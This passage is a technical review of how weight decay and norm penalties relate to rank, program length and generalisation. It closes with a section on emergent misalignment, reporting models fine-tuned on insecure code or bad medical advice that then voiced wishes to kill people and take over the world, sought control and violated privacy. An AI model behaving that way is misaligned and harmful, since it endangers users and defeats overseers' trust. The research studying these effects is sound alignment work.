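Classifiers with more outputs can have weights of higher rank, but a proxy may need as many classes as the intended rule. For example, sorting ten digits by colour takes ten groups, as does sorting them by shape. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) shows that under weight decay, the rank of a layer's weights is tied to the number of groups into which the network sorts its examples. Once training has settled, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the unpenalised loss. Each example contributes a gradient of rank at most 1, so if the examples within each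 of K groups have become identical at some layer, later weight matrices have rank at most K. If they are only nearly identical, the rank is approximately K, with an error bound that loosens as weight decay gets weaker.

The most direct evidence linking proxies to lower rank comes from *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (2022). It trains small image classifiers on coloured handwritten digits and varies how often the colour matches the label. The more often it matches, the lower the rank of the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. We would expect this if relying on colour takes fewer dimensions than relying on shape. But a stronger match also leaves fewer exceptions, and fitting exceptions may take extra dimensions. The experiment also doesn't measure the weight norm that each rule would need.

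### Skip connections, convolutions and language models

Jacot's argument about copying does not carry over directly to transformers, because they have skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer without using any weights. Keeping many numbers from one layer to the next therefore adds nothing to the weight norm. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that some preference for low rank remains, because the layers that read the input in and write the output out still need weights.

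Boix-Adsera calculates the weight norm exactly for linear networks with skip connections. If weight decay penalises every layer equally and each skip connection passes over two weight matrices, as in part of a transformer, then at infinite depth a singular value s adds 2s to the weight norm if s is at most 1, and 2 + 2 ln s if it is larger. In the table example, the proxy's entry of 2 still gives a lower weight norm than the intended entry of 0 (3.83 against 4.06), but an entry of about 1.1 gives the lowest, 3.71. A small second singular value adds little to the weight norm in these networks, whereas in a very deep network without skip connections it adds nearly as much as a large one.

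The balance changes if the penalty differs between layers. Penalizing the layers between input and output much more lightly brings the total penalty close to a count of singular values. Boix-Adsera extends this result to bottleneck rank in nonlinear networks. Penalizing them much more heavily brings the total penalty back to the sum of singular values, as at depth 2.

*Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (Wen and Jacot, 2024) argues that in convolutional networks, which developers often use for images, the squared weight norm per layer depends on how many spatial frequencies the middle layers keep. Low frequencies describe broad patches and high ones fine detail. If the layers also average neighbouring pixels, high frequencies need more norm, and a frequency whose strength is halved by averaging needs four times as much squared norm per layer. The outline of a cow does not necessarily need more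 norm than a proxy such as a green background, because the first few layers can detect the outline and turn it into a coarse signal, so the middle layers do not have to keep the fine detail.

How much weight decay lowers rank depends on its strength. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trains fully connected networks on a regression dataset with four weight decay strengths. The weights aligned with the features at the strongest setting, 0.001, but not at 0.0001 or below. The paper links this alignment to low rank.

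Language models trained with ordinary settings show little sign of low rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* measures rank in the attention layers of models with a billion weights. Attention uses the product of two weight matrices to decide which words to draw on, and the product of two others to decide what information to pass along. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both products, as the depth-2 formula predicts, but both stayed close to full rank at the default λ = 0.1. At λ = 1.0, the rank of the first product fell by about half, while the second stayed nearly full rank. In another family of models, the second product's rank held steady up to λ = 1.0 and then collapsed, along with the model's performance.

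*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a modified form of weight decay that lowers rank more directly, in a language model with 257 million weights. It measures effective rank, a count of singular values in which small ones count for less. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank and raised the loss on new text. Cutting each weight matrix down to its effective rank after training preserved the model's quality, but reducing the rank below that sharply lowered it. The remaining directions were useful for prediction, so a low-rank proxy would have to reduce the weight norm enough to make up for the predictions it got wrong.

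## Short programs and small weights

The fourth premise of the argument is that simpler functions need less weight norm. Functions with fewer bends or lower rank often do, as earlier sections showed. But many arguments about proxies use "simple" to mean that a short program can compute the function. A function's Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. "Go to the corner" plausibly takes fewer bits than "go to the cheese", because the second program also has to recognise cheese. A recent theorem shows that weight norm follows program length for one kind of network, in the limit of very complex functions. But in some smaller cases researchers have checked, the intended function has the shorter description and the larger norm.

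### A theorem about looped transformers

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same block of layers over and over, with a workspace that grows by one position per step. Such a network can run any program. Each of its weights is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let R(f) be the smallest weight norm of any such network, of any size, that computes f on all inputs. Then

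R(f)/δ² ≈ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight has a size of at least δ and adds at least δ² to the norm, so a network with norm R has at most r = R/δ² nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing and can be removed, which leaves at most about r neurons. This means log₂ r bits are enough to identify the neuron each weight comes from. The rest of the description, including the weights' values, takes a number of bits proportional to r, so the whole network fits into a program of about r log₂ r bits. Since no program for f is shorter than K(f), r must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

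The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero weights. Choosing one position out of a million records about 20 bits, but the weight placed there adds only δ² to the norm. To store n bits, the construction uses a square matrix with about n/(log₂ n)² rows, in which about n/log₂ n entries equal δ and the rest are zero. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, using a row pointer and a column pointer, and copies what it reads into the workspace. Another circuit, the same for every program, then runs the program. The reading circuit grows only with the number of rows, so for very long programs the stored entries account for nearly all of the norm.

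The formula is not accurate for programs as short as a million bits. With δ = 1, it gives a norm of about 50,000. Musat's construction would have a norm of about 400,000, before counting the circuit that runs the program. The other half of the proof shows, at best, that no network could have a norm below about 63,000. A better-tuned construction would narrow the gap between these upper and lower bounds, but the current proof cannot establish whether an intended function whose shortest program is a million bits has a higher norm than a proxy whose shortest program is 800,000 bits.

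The choice of programming language can also affect the ranking. Translating programs between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. This hardly matters for very complex functions, but if two functions' shortest programs differ by only 200 bits, a different language may reverse their order. The theorem is more informative when one function is many times as complex as the other. Some people believe human values are that much more complex than their proxies.

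Musat also works out which function a norm penalty would select if training found the best possible solution. Each function's total is the number of bits in its program plus the number needed to encode the training labels given its predictions. If λ grows in the right proportion to the logarithm of the smallest possible total, the ratio between the total of the function with the lowest penalised loss and that minimum approaches 1. Musat points out that this function need not be the one with the smallest total. When the smallest total is a million bits, a total 1 percent larger has 10,000 extra bits, which is enough for a different rule.

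The theorem is about the best solution over all networks and doesn't describe how training reaches it. It also doesn't extend to networks with random weights. Musat shows that when every weight of a very wide looped network is drawn independently, the network either almost never has a small norm or almost always outputs nothing.

### Circuit size in networks without loops

Most networks do not loop, so circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT operations needed to compute a function, is a more natural measure of simplicity for them. A rule that repeats one short step a million times has a short program but may need a large circuit, because the circuit needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition.

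*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates circuit size to a measure of weight size in residual networks (ResNets), which have skip connections. The measure is roughly the sum of the weights' absolute values, each multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the output. Jacot uses it instead of the weight norm, which mostly reflects rank in deep fully connected networks.

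If the measure equals C, one can delete all but about C²/ε² of the network's connections and change its output by no more than about ε. The pruned network converts into a circuit of similar size. Jacot also shows how to build a ResNet from a series of circuits, which gives a bound in the other direction. Because there is a gap between the two bounds, minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible. If 1,000 operations would be enough, the guarantee allows a million. The measure could therefore be lower for a function that needs 10,000 operations than for one that needs 1,000.

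Circuits and ResNets also differ in how they handle abrupt changes. A step function, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, needs only a tiny circuit. But Jacot's norm for ResNets also limits how suddenly a function can change, and a perfect step has infinite norm.

### A counter with very large weights

Exact rules often depend on such abrupt changes. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) study the task of predicting each next symbol, including the end of the string, in strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. An LSTM is a network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, with gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the memory. They set the weights of one LSTM by hand so that its memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. It made no mistakes at any n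 up to 1,500, the largest they tested.

They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on 1,000 strings with n at most 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings that were one b short. It had learned a counter in its memory that slowly drifted. Exact counting is the intended function, and the drifting counter is a proxy that fits the training data equally well.

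Lan and colleagues then compared the two networks under several objectives. For each network, they moved the weights in two random directions and recorded the lowest value they found nearby.

| Objective | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| With L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 372,000 | 420 |
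| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The L2 penalty is λ times the weight norm, and the L1 penalty uses absolute values instead of squares. Both are much lower for the trained network than for the hand-built one. The description length, which is the cross-entropy plus the number of bits needed to write down the network, is lower for the hand-built network. Each weight is written as a fraction, and fractions with larger numerators or denominators take more bits. In this encoding, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits and adds 16,129 to the weight norm, while a weight of 0.637, or 637/1000, takes 43 bits and adds 0.41.

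Almost all of the hand-built network's norm comes from the weights that control its memory. The gates are sigmoid functions, which get close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. If the gate that preserves the memory were at 0.99, the count would shrink by 1 percent at every step. Lan and colleagues therefore use weights of 127 and 254 to push the gates, and the values that enter the memory, as close to their limits as the arithmetic allows. The squares of these 16 weights add up to about 403,000, compared with about 1,100 for the output layer.

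The comparison covers only the regions around a few networks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a low norm and perfect performance might exist elsewhere, though they think it unlikely. The trained network's description length also depends on how its weights are rounded. Lan and colleagues converted them to fractions with denominators of up to 1,000, and coarser fractions might have shortened the description without changing the network's answers.

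### Six artificial languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. These include Dyck-1, which consists of correctly matched parentheses; Dyck-2, which adds square brackets; an arithmetic language of nested sums of ones; and a toy English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, the researchers put a copy of a small recurrent network that solves the task into a population of random networks. They then ran an evolutionary search, which altered units, connections and weights and kept the networks with the lowest penalised loss.

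The table compares the correct network they started from with the one the search selected under an L2 penalty. The last two columns give the loss on test strings, as a percentage above the best possible loss.

| Language | Norm, correct network | Norm, selected with L2 | Excess test loss, L2 | Excess test loss, description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, n b's | 15.0 | 2.9 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
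| n a's, n b's, n c's | 16.4 | 3.3 | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 15.0 | 24.7 | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic | 54.7 | 15.9 | 1.4% | −0.4% |
| Toy English | 61.0 | 8.2 | 21.0% | 2.0% |

In four of the six languages, the L2 penalty led the search to a network with a smaller norm and worse predictions than the correct one. For Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, the correct network had the smaller norm, but the search selected other networks because they fitted accidental patterns in the training strings. In Dyck-1, the selected network's norm was about 10 higher than the correct network's, but its total training loss was 65 lower. The norm penalty did not favour the proxy for these two languages, but it failed to prevent overfitting.

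All six networks selected with L2 gave zero probability to at least one symbol that occurred in the test strings. This would have made their test loss infinite, so the researchers replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. The percentages depend partly on that choice.

For three of the languages, they also ran gradient descent from the correct weights with a strong L2 penalty (λ = 1). On Dyck-1, the norm fell from 104.6 to 100.9 while the excess test loss rose from 0.8 to 4.4 percent. Without a penalty, the excess loss rose only to 1.0 percent. So in this case, shrinking the weights moved the network away from the intended function.

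### Why small weights and short descriptions come apart

These experiments do not contradict Musat's theorem. In the theorem, every nonzero weight has a minimum size, so storing more information eventually requires more nonzero weights and a larger norm. With finer precision, a single small weight can hold many digits. Abudy and colleagues compare 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. The second number is smaller but takes more bits to write down. Lan and colleagues mention a known scheme that packs a sequence of bits into one fraction below 1, which would have a smaller norm than a weight of 1. They doubt that gradient descent would find anything so extreme, but think that networks could use milder versions of this scheme to memorise accidental patterns in the training data.

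Real networks also have finite precision, but their smallest possible weights are tiny compared with those that sharp gates need. If δ is 0.001, a single weight of 127 adds as much to the norm as 16 billion weights of the smallest size. Musat's construction doesn't need such large weights, because its attention layers can pick out one position exactly. The circuits that read and run the program use weights no larger than 1, and their norm is negligible compared with that of a long enough program. Counting a's and b's takes a very short program, so in the LSTM nearly all of the norm comes from the weights that carry it out.

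The hand-built LSTM also has a larger norm than its function requires. Lan and colleagues chose 127 because it is the largest integer that fits in seven bits, which keeps the description short but doesn't minimize the norm. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 at an input of 18, so smaller values would work. An LSTM also adds two separate biases in each gate, and splitting a bias equally between them halves its contribution to the norm. With smaller values and split biases, the network should still count correctly, and its norm would fall from about 404,000 to about 7,700. The trained network's norm is still 18 times smaller, at about 420, but there may be untried ways to count with a smaller norm.

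The two sets of experiments show that the norm depends heavily on which functions the network can use. For the same language of a's and b's, Abudy and colleagues' correct network has a norm of 15. It can use step functions, which switch abruptly without large weights. A version limited to smooth functions, which gradient descent can handle, has a norm of 719.

Some of their results suggest that the correct networks do not have the lowest norm available. When the evolutionary search could change only the weights, the L2 penalty led to a network for a's and b's with a norm of 4.4 and an excess test loss of 0.1 percent. That network may still fail on long strings. Such failures would barely affect the test loss, which counts each string in proportion to its probability, because strings with n above 21 make up only about 0.06 percent of the total probability.

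### Training on description length

If description length ranks these functions better than norm does, developers might want to train on it directly. The code for fractions is unsuitable for gradient descent, because a tiny change in a weight can make its description much longer or shorter. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) construct a smooth alternative for transformers.

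A norm penalty amounts to assuming that the weights come from a single bell curve centred on zero, which makes large weights improbable. Shaw and colleagues use a mixture of bell curves and let training adjust their centres and widths. A weight close to the centre of a narrow curve then takes few bits to describe, even if the centre is far from zero. They prove that, as the network's resources grow, minimizing an objective of this kind can compress any dataset to within a fixed number of bits of the best program's result.

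They tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. All three networks below fitted the training set perfectly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary training | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
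| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective favours the intended function by a factor of more than 3,000, but training from random weights did not reach it. In a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues saw the separate bell curves merge into one during training, which removes the advantage over a norm penalty and may explain the failure. For parity, the argument therefore fails at its second premise, because training ended far from the function that scores best on the objective.

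### When the intended rule wins on longer inputs

Counting and parity both test length generalisation, or whether a rule learned on short inputs carries over to longer ones. The intended function follows the rule at every length, while a proxy follows it only up to some length beyond the training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that a penalty on the size of weights, among other things, can favour the intended function.

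A hypothetical learner chooses among transformers that can read up to n symbols. It picks one that reproduces the rule exactly on every input of up to n/2 symbols and has nearly the lowest possible penalty. The penalty adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the rank of certain matrices and the sizes of the largest matrices and vectors. It also includes a term that discourages attention between positions based on their distance, so that distant positions do not influence each other by accident.

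Suppose one fixed algorithm computes the rule at all lengths and makes only limited use of the symbols' positions. Huang and colleagues prove that once n is large enough, the learner's choice is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The penalty for the fixed algorithm does not grow with n, and only a finite number of algorithms have a penalty that low. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length. Eventually new training data rule out all the proxies, as with the cows on sand, and only correct algorithms are left.

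To find out which rules qualify, they use C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. It can express matched parentheses and strings of n a's, n b's and n c's. This second set of strings is a harder version of the one for which the exact LSTM needed such large weights. Part of the difference in weight size comes from the theory's assumptions. Attention can compute each symbol's share of the string without large weights by averaging over all positions, and the model includes step functions that turn a small difference between two shares into a definite answer.

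Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers do not qualify. Huang and colleagues prove that, for these tasks, the number of layers or heads, the precision, or the size or rank of the weights must grow with input length. Yet both tasks have very short programs, which a looped transformer like Musat's could run with a fixed norm because it can reuse the same weights for as many steps as the input requires. Whether a short program means a small norm therefore depends on the architecture. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) concludes that if training tends to find simpler solutions, transformers are unlikely to generalise to longer inputs on tasks outside C-RASP.

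Experiments agree well with these predictions. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. Copying worked when no symbol appeared twice, a case C-RASP can handle, but was difficult when symbols repeated. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) finds the same pattern with training inputs of up to 200 symbols and test inputs of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily with length for the others.

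Huang and colleagues chose the training settings partly by how well the models did on inputs of up to 100 symbols, so the longer inputs were not entirely unseen. The experiments also compare different rules, not different penalties, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from weight size. Standard training does not use the theory's penalty, and a real learner sees only a sample of the short inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that later guarantees rely on a similar idealised learner.

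The theorem also does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a proof that no method can compute the required length for every C-RASP program, although it derives bounds for two restricted versions of the language. A developer who trains on inputs of up to 50 symbols may therefore be unable to tell whether the intended rule is already the simplest one that fits, or whether ruling out the last simpler proxy would take inputs of 5,000 symbols.

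## Narrow and general behaviour in fine-tuned language models

The norm comparisons so far involve linear classifiers, small networks and theorems. The closest equivalent in a language model comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when answering unrelated questions.

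Because the training data contain only the narrow task, a model can in principle fit them equally well with a narrow solution, which misbehaves only on that task, or a general one, which misbehaves everywhere. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained models of both kinds and compared the weight norm each needed.

### Forcing a narrow solution

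Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. They first tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine by mixing in good advice from other domains. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. Diluting the bad advice to 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but it also reduced bad medical advice to less than 5 percent of the time.

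Penalising changes in behaviour outside medicine worked better. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the medical examples into close parallels in other domains, such as finance. Training minimised cross-entropy as usual on the medical examples. On the parallel examples, it penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model, which measures how far their output probabilities differ. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could look just as narrow but become generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up its fine-tuned weights. They left such models out of the comparison.

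Narrow and general versions of three kinds of adapter were trained. An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a frozen model. The simplest kind, a steering vector, shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every input. A rank-1 LoRA adapter has two lists of weights, a and b, and changes a layer's output by (a·x)b, where x is the layer's input, so the size of the shift depends on the input. A rank-32 LoRA adapter adds up 32 such terms. All the adapters acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

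### Efficiency and stability

Turner and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small norm. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each trained adapter by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The narrow solutions typically reached their lowest loss at a larger norm than the general solutions did. Even at its best norm, each narrow solution had a higher loss than the general solution for the same kind of adapter.

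The general solution had a lower weight norm than the narrow one, even though it changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's on both medical and general questions.

To measure stability, they added noise to the adapter weights according to

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x now stands for the adapter weights, y is random noise at right angles to them and ε sets the noise level. At ε = 0.6, the adapter keeps 80 percent of its original weights and gains 60 percent of the noise. If y is as long as x, the norm stays the same, so the test measures sensitivity to direction rather than size. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level. Stability is thus a separate advantage from low norm, and closer to the tolerance for noise that D'Angelo and colleagues think weight decay promotes.

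The researchers also removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training. Both steering vectors and LoRA adapters drifted back to the general solution, but the drift alone is not enough to determine whether loss, norm or stability caused it.

Changing the learning rate schedule doesn't seem to produce a narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They found no run with clearly less general misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, general misalignment increased as training loss fell.

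### The cost of a condition

The proposed explanation is that a narrow behaviour needs a condition. To give bad advice only on medical questions, the model must tell them apart from other questions, which it doesn't need to do if it gives bad advice on every question. A rank-1 adapter shows how this requirement can increase the norm.

Suppose a medical question has activations x = (1, 0.3). The first number represents what all requests for advice have in common, and the second is specific to medicine. A finance question has activations (1, 0). To produce a shift of size 1 on medical questions, the adapter needs a·x = 1.

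| Solution | Weights a | Length of a | Shift on medical question | Shift on finance question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.92, 0.28 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Narrow | 0, 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow solution can't use the strong shared signal, so it needs a large weight on the weak medical one. Once a and b are balanced, as in the single ReLU unit, the adapter's norm is proportional to the length of a. The condition makes the norm about 3.5 times as large.

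A steering vector adds the same shift to every input and has no weights that could detect whether a question is medical. Its effect is narrow only if the model's later layers turn that shift into bad advice for medical questions alone.

A condition can also raise the loss. One of the post's authors suggested in the discussion that a narrow model has a high loss when it fails to recognise a medical question, because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95 percent of the questions but only 0.01 on the rest. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.28.

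One reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. A reply argued that uncertainty alone raises the loss. For example, jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95 percent confident that it should give bad advice must assign that advice less probability than a model that is certain. If the reply is right, a narrow model should give bad advice less confidently on questions that seem less medical, but the post did not test this.

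#### Concepts from pretraining

As discussed earlier, a strong feature in the input needs less weight than a faint one. An adapter's inputs are the pretrained model's activations, so it needs little weight to change a trait that those activations represent strongly. Pretraining can therefore make it possible for an adapter to change a complicated trait such as malice with little weight, even though a network trained from scratch would first have to learn that trait.

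Some evidence suggests that different harmful tasks draw on the same concepts. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on such tasks changes the weights in similar directions, and that interpolating between models fine-tuned on two of them produces models that still behave harmfully.

Turner and colleagues leave open why pretraining produces such a broad concept of misalignment. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a post about a small research project, suggests that the breadth comes from the text that models learn to predict. Few sources are reliable about everything except medicine, so a separate feature for bad medical advice would seldom predict that text better than a general feature for bad advice. Its author suspects that large enough models do develop finer distinctions.

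### Making a narrow solution easier

If the narrow solution has a larger weight norm because it depends on a condition, making that condition easier to detect should reduce the difference. In the two-number example, raising the medical signal from 0.3 to 1 reduces the ratio between the two norms from 3.5 to 1.4. The *Flamingos* project tested this idea by fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice with an odd system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), such as "flamingo burrito".

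Without the prompt, the fine-tuned model was almost as well behaved on non-medical questions as before fine-tuning, but with the prompt it was as misaligned as a model fine-tuned in the usual way. So it had learned to make its general misbehaviour depend on the prompt, as the explanation predicts. But it also gave bad medical advice whether or not the prompt was present. Either the prompt or a medical question was enough to trigger bad behaviour, a condition that seems more complicated than a medical question alone. The author has no firm explanation for this. The project ran each setting only once and did not measure norms.

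Another approach is to add training examples that the general solution gets wrong. Good answers to ordinary questions are exceptions to "always misbehave", and exceptions can make a proxy need a higher weight norm than the intended rule. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added 5 percent benign examples to harmful training sets. They left out refusals and chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did.

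| Training data, 7-billion-weight model | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With random benign examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With selected benign examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues made the misbehaviour mostly narrow by adding a little benign data, whereas Turner and colleagues' mixtures had failed to do so with much more. The two groups used different models. Their benign data also differed, as Turner and colleagues added good advice from other domains, while Kaczér and colleagues used a varied set of instructions and answers. Neither group established which difference mattered, and each figure in the table comes from a single run.

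### The norm of a change

Turner and colleagues measured the norm of a change to a pretrained model. Weight decay on an adapter shrinks this change and so pulls the model back toward its pretrained state, rather than pulling all the weights toward zero as in ordinary training. If W₀ stands for the pretrained weights and Δ for the change, the norm of the whole network is

‖W₀ + Δ‖² = ‖W₀‖² + 2W₀·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

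A larger change to the original weights W₀ can still produce a network with a smaller norm, because the norm also depends on the direction of the change relative to W₀. Suppose W₀ has length 100, so its squared norm is 10,000. A general solution that changes the weights by length 1 at right angles to W₀ raises the squared norm to 10,001. A narrow solution that changes them by length 2, with a component of −0.05 along W₀, lowers it to 9,994.

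The experiment also can't separate the effect of norm from the effect of loss. The general solution had a lower loss and a smaller norm, so its penalised loss would be lower at any strength of weight decay, including zero. A better test of weight decay would compare narrow and general solutions with the same training loss, and check whether stronger decay moved training toward the solution with the smaller norm.

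"Intended" also has an unusual meaning here. The intended function is to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, and the proxy is to behave badly everywhere. The proxy needs a lower weight norm because it leaves out a condition. The same reasoning would apply to harmless behaviour. If a designer wanted a model to be honest about everything, and the proxy was to be honest only about medicine, the proxy would have the extra condition and need the higher norm.

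### Broad good conduct

If a general trait requires a lower weight norm than a narrow one, training a model to behave well in one area might improve its behaviour elsewhere. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to be helpful and gave unsafe responses to more than 90 percent of harmful requests. They fine-tuned versions of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. They then tested these versions on many kinds of harmful request, including for help with weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. The rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points even in the version that improved least.

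Much of this improvement could come from the models simply learning to refuse, because safe answers to harmful requests are often refusals. But Del Pinal and colleagues found that other traits also carried over. They had written the safe answers to fit different ethical theories, and models trained on the consequentialist answers agreed more than before with utilitarian statements and less with statements about following moral rules regardless of the consequences.

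*Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a class project at Harvard, found a smaller effect in a model with a billion weights. Fine-tuning on 6,000 good answers about bioethics raised the model's alignment score on environmental policy from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, after an earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed. The improvement seemed to come mainly from the model answering the question more directly.

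We would expect these results if broadly good behaviour required only a small change to the weights, but neither project measured norms. A direct test would be to repeat Turner and colleagues' comparison for good behaviour, by training one model to become safe only about harassment and another to become safe in general, then checking whether the first required a larger change.

Even if good conduct takes little weight norm to learn, bad conduct may also take little. In a linear adapter, moving the activations along a direction takes the same weight norm as moving them the opposite way. If one direction separates good from bad conduct, a model that represents it strongly could be easy to fine-tune toward either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is consistent with this. Pretraining on more text about well-behaved AI made models less misaligned initially, but they still became broadly misaligned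 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

### How general is the general solution?

Later work has found that general misalignment depends heavily on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and only two models became generally misaligned both times. In the runs where general misalignment appeared, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average before it became detectable. Training reached a mostly narrow solution first and a general one later, so the general solution isn't always the easiest to find.

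Bad medical advice made all 12 models generally misaligned, and the misalignment appeared so early in training that stopping before it would have meant losing much of the task performance. The researchers suggest that bad medical advice is closer in meaning to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Misalignment also increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. One would expect the opposite if larger models had finer concepts that lowered the weight norm of narrow solutions.

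Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that 200 benign examples could remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and further harmful training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again.

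Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, but concluded that both the misalignment and its reversal are very sensitive to superficial features of the data. This sensitivity makes it harder to predict which solution other data would favour. It does not directly undermine the norm comparison, because Turner and colleagues measured the loss of their narrow and general solutions on the same medical examples.

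Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the general solution also has limits. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. They calculated this figure from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

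Li and colleagues found that the same training content caused 52.5 percent less general misalignment on average when it was presented as coding tasks instead of requests for advice. They also compared the directions in a model's activations associated with misalignment after training on different data. For one model, the medical-advice and financial-advice directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent.

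So pretraining may supply several broad traits that are easy to strengthen, rather than a single trait of malice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites similar evidence from behaviour. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

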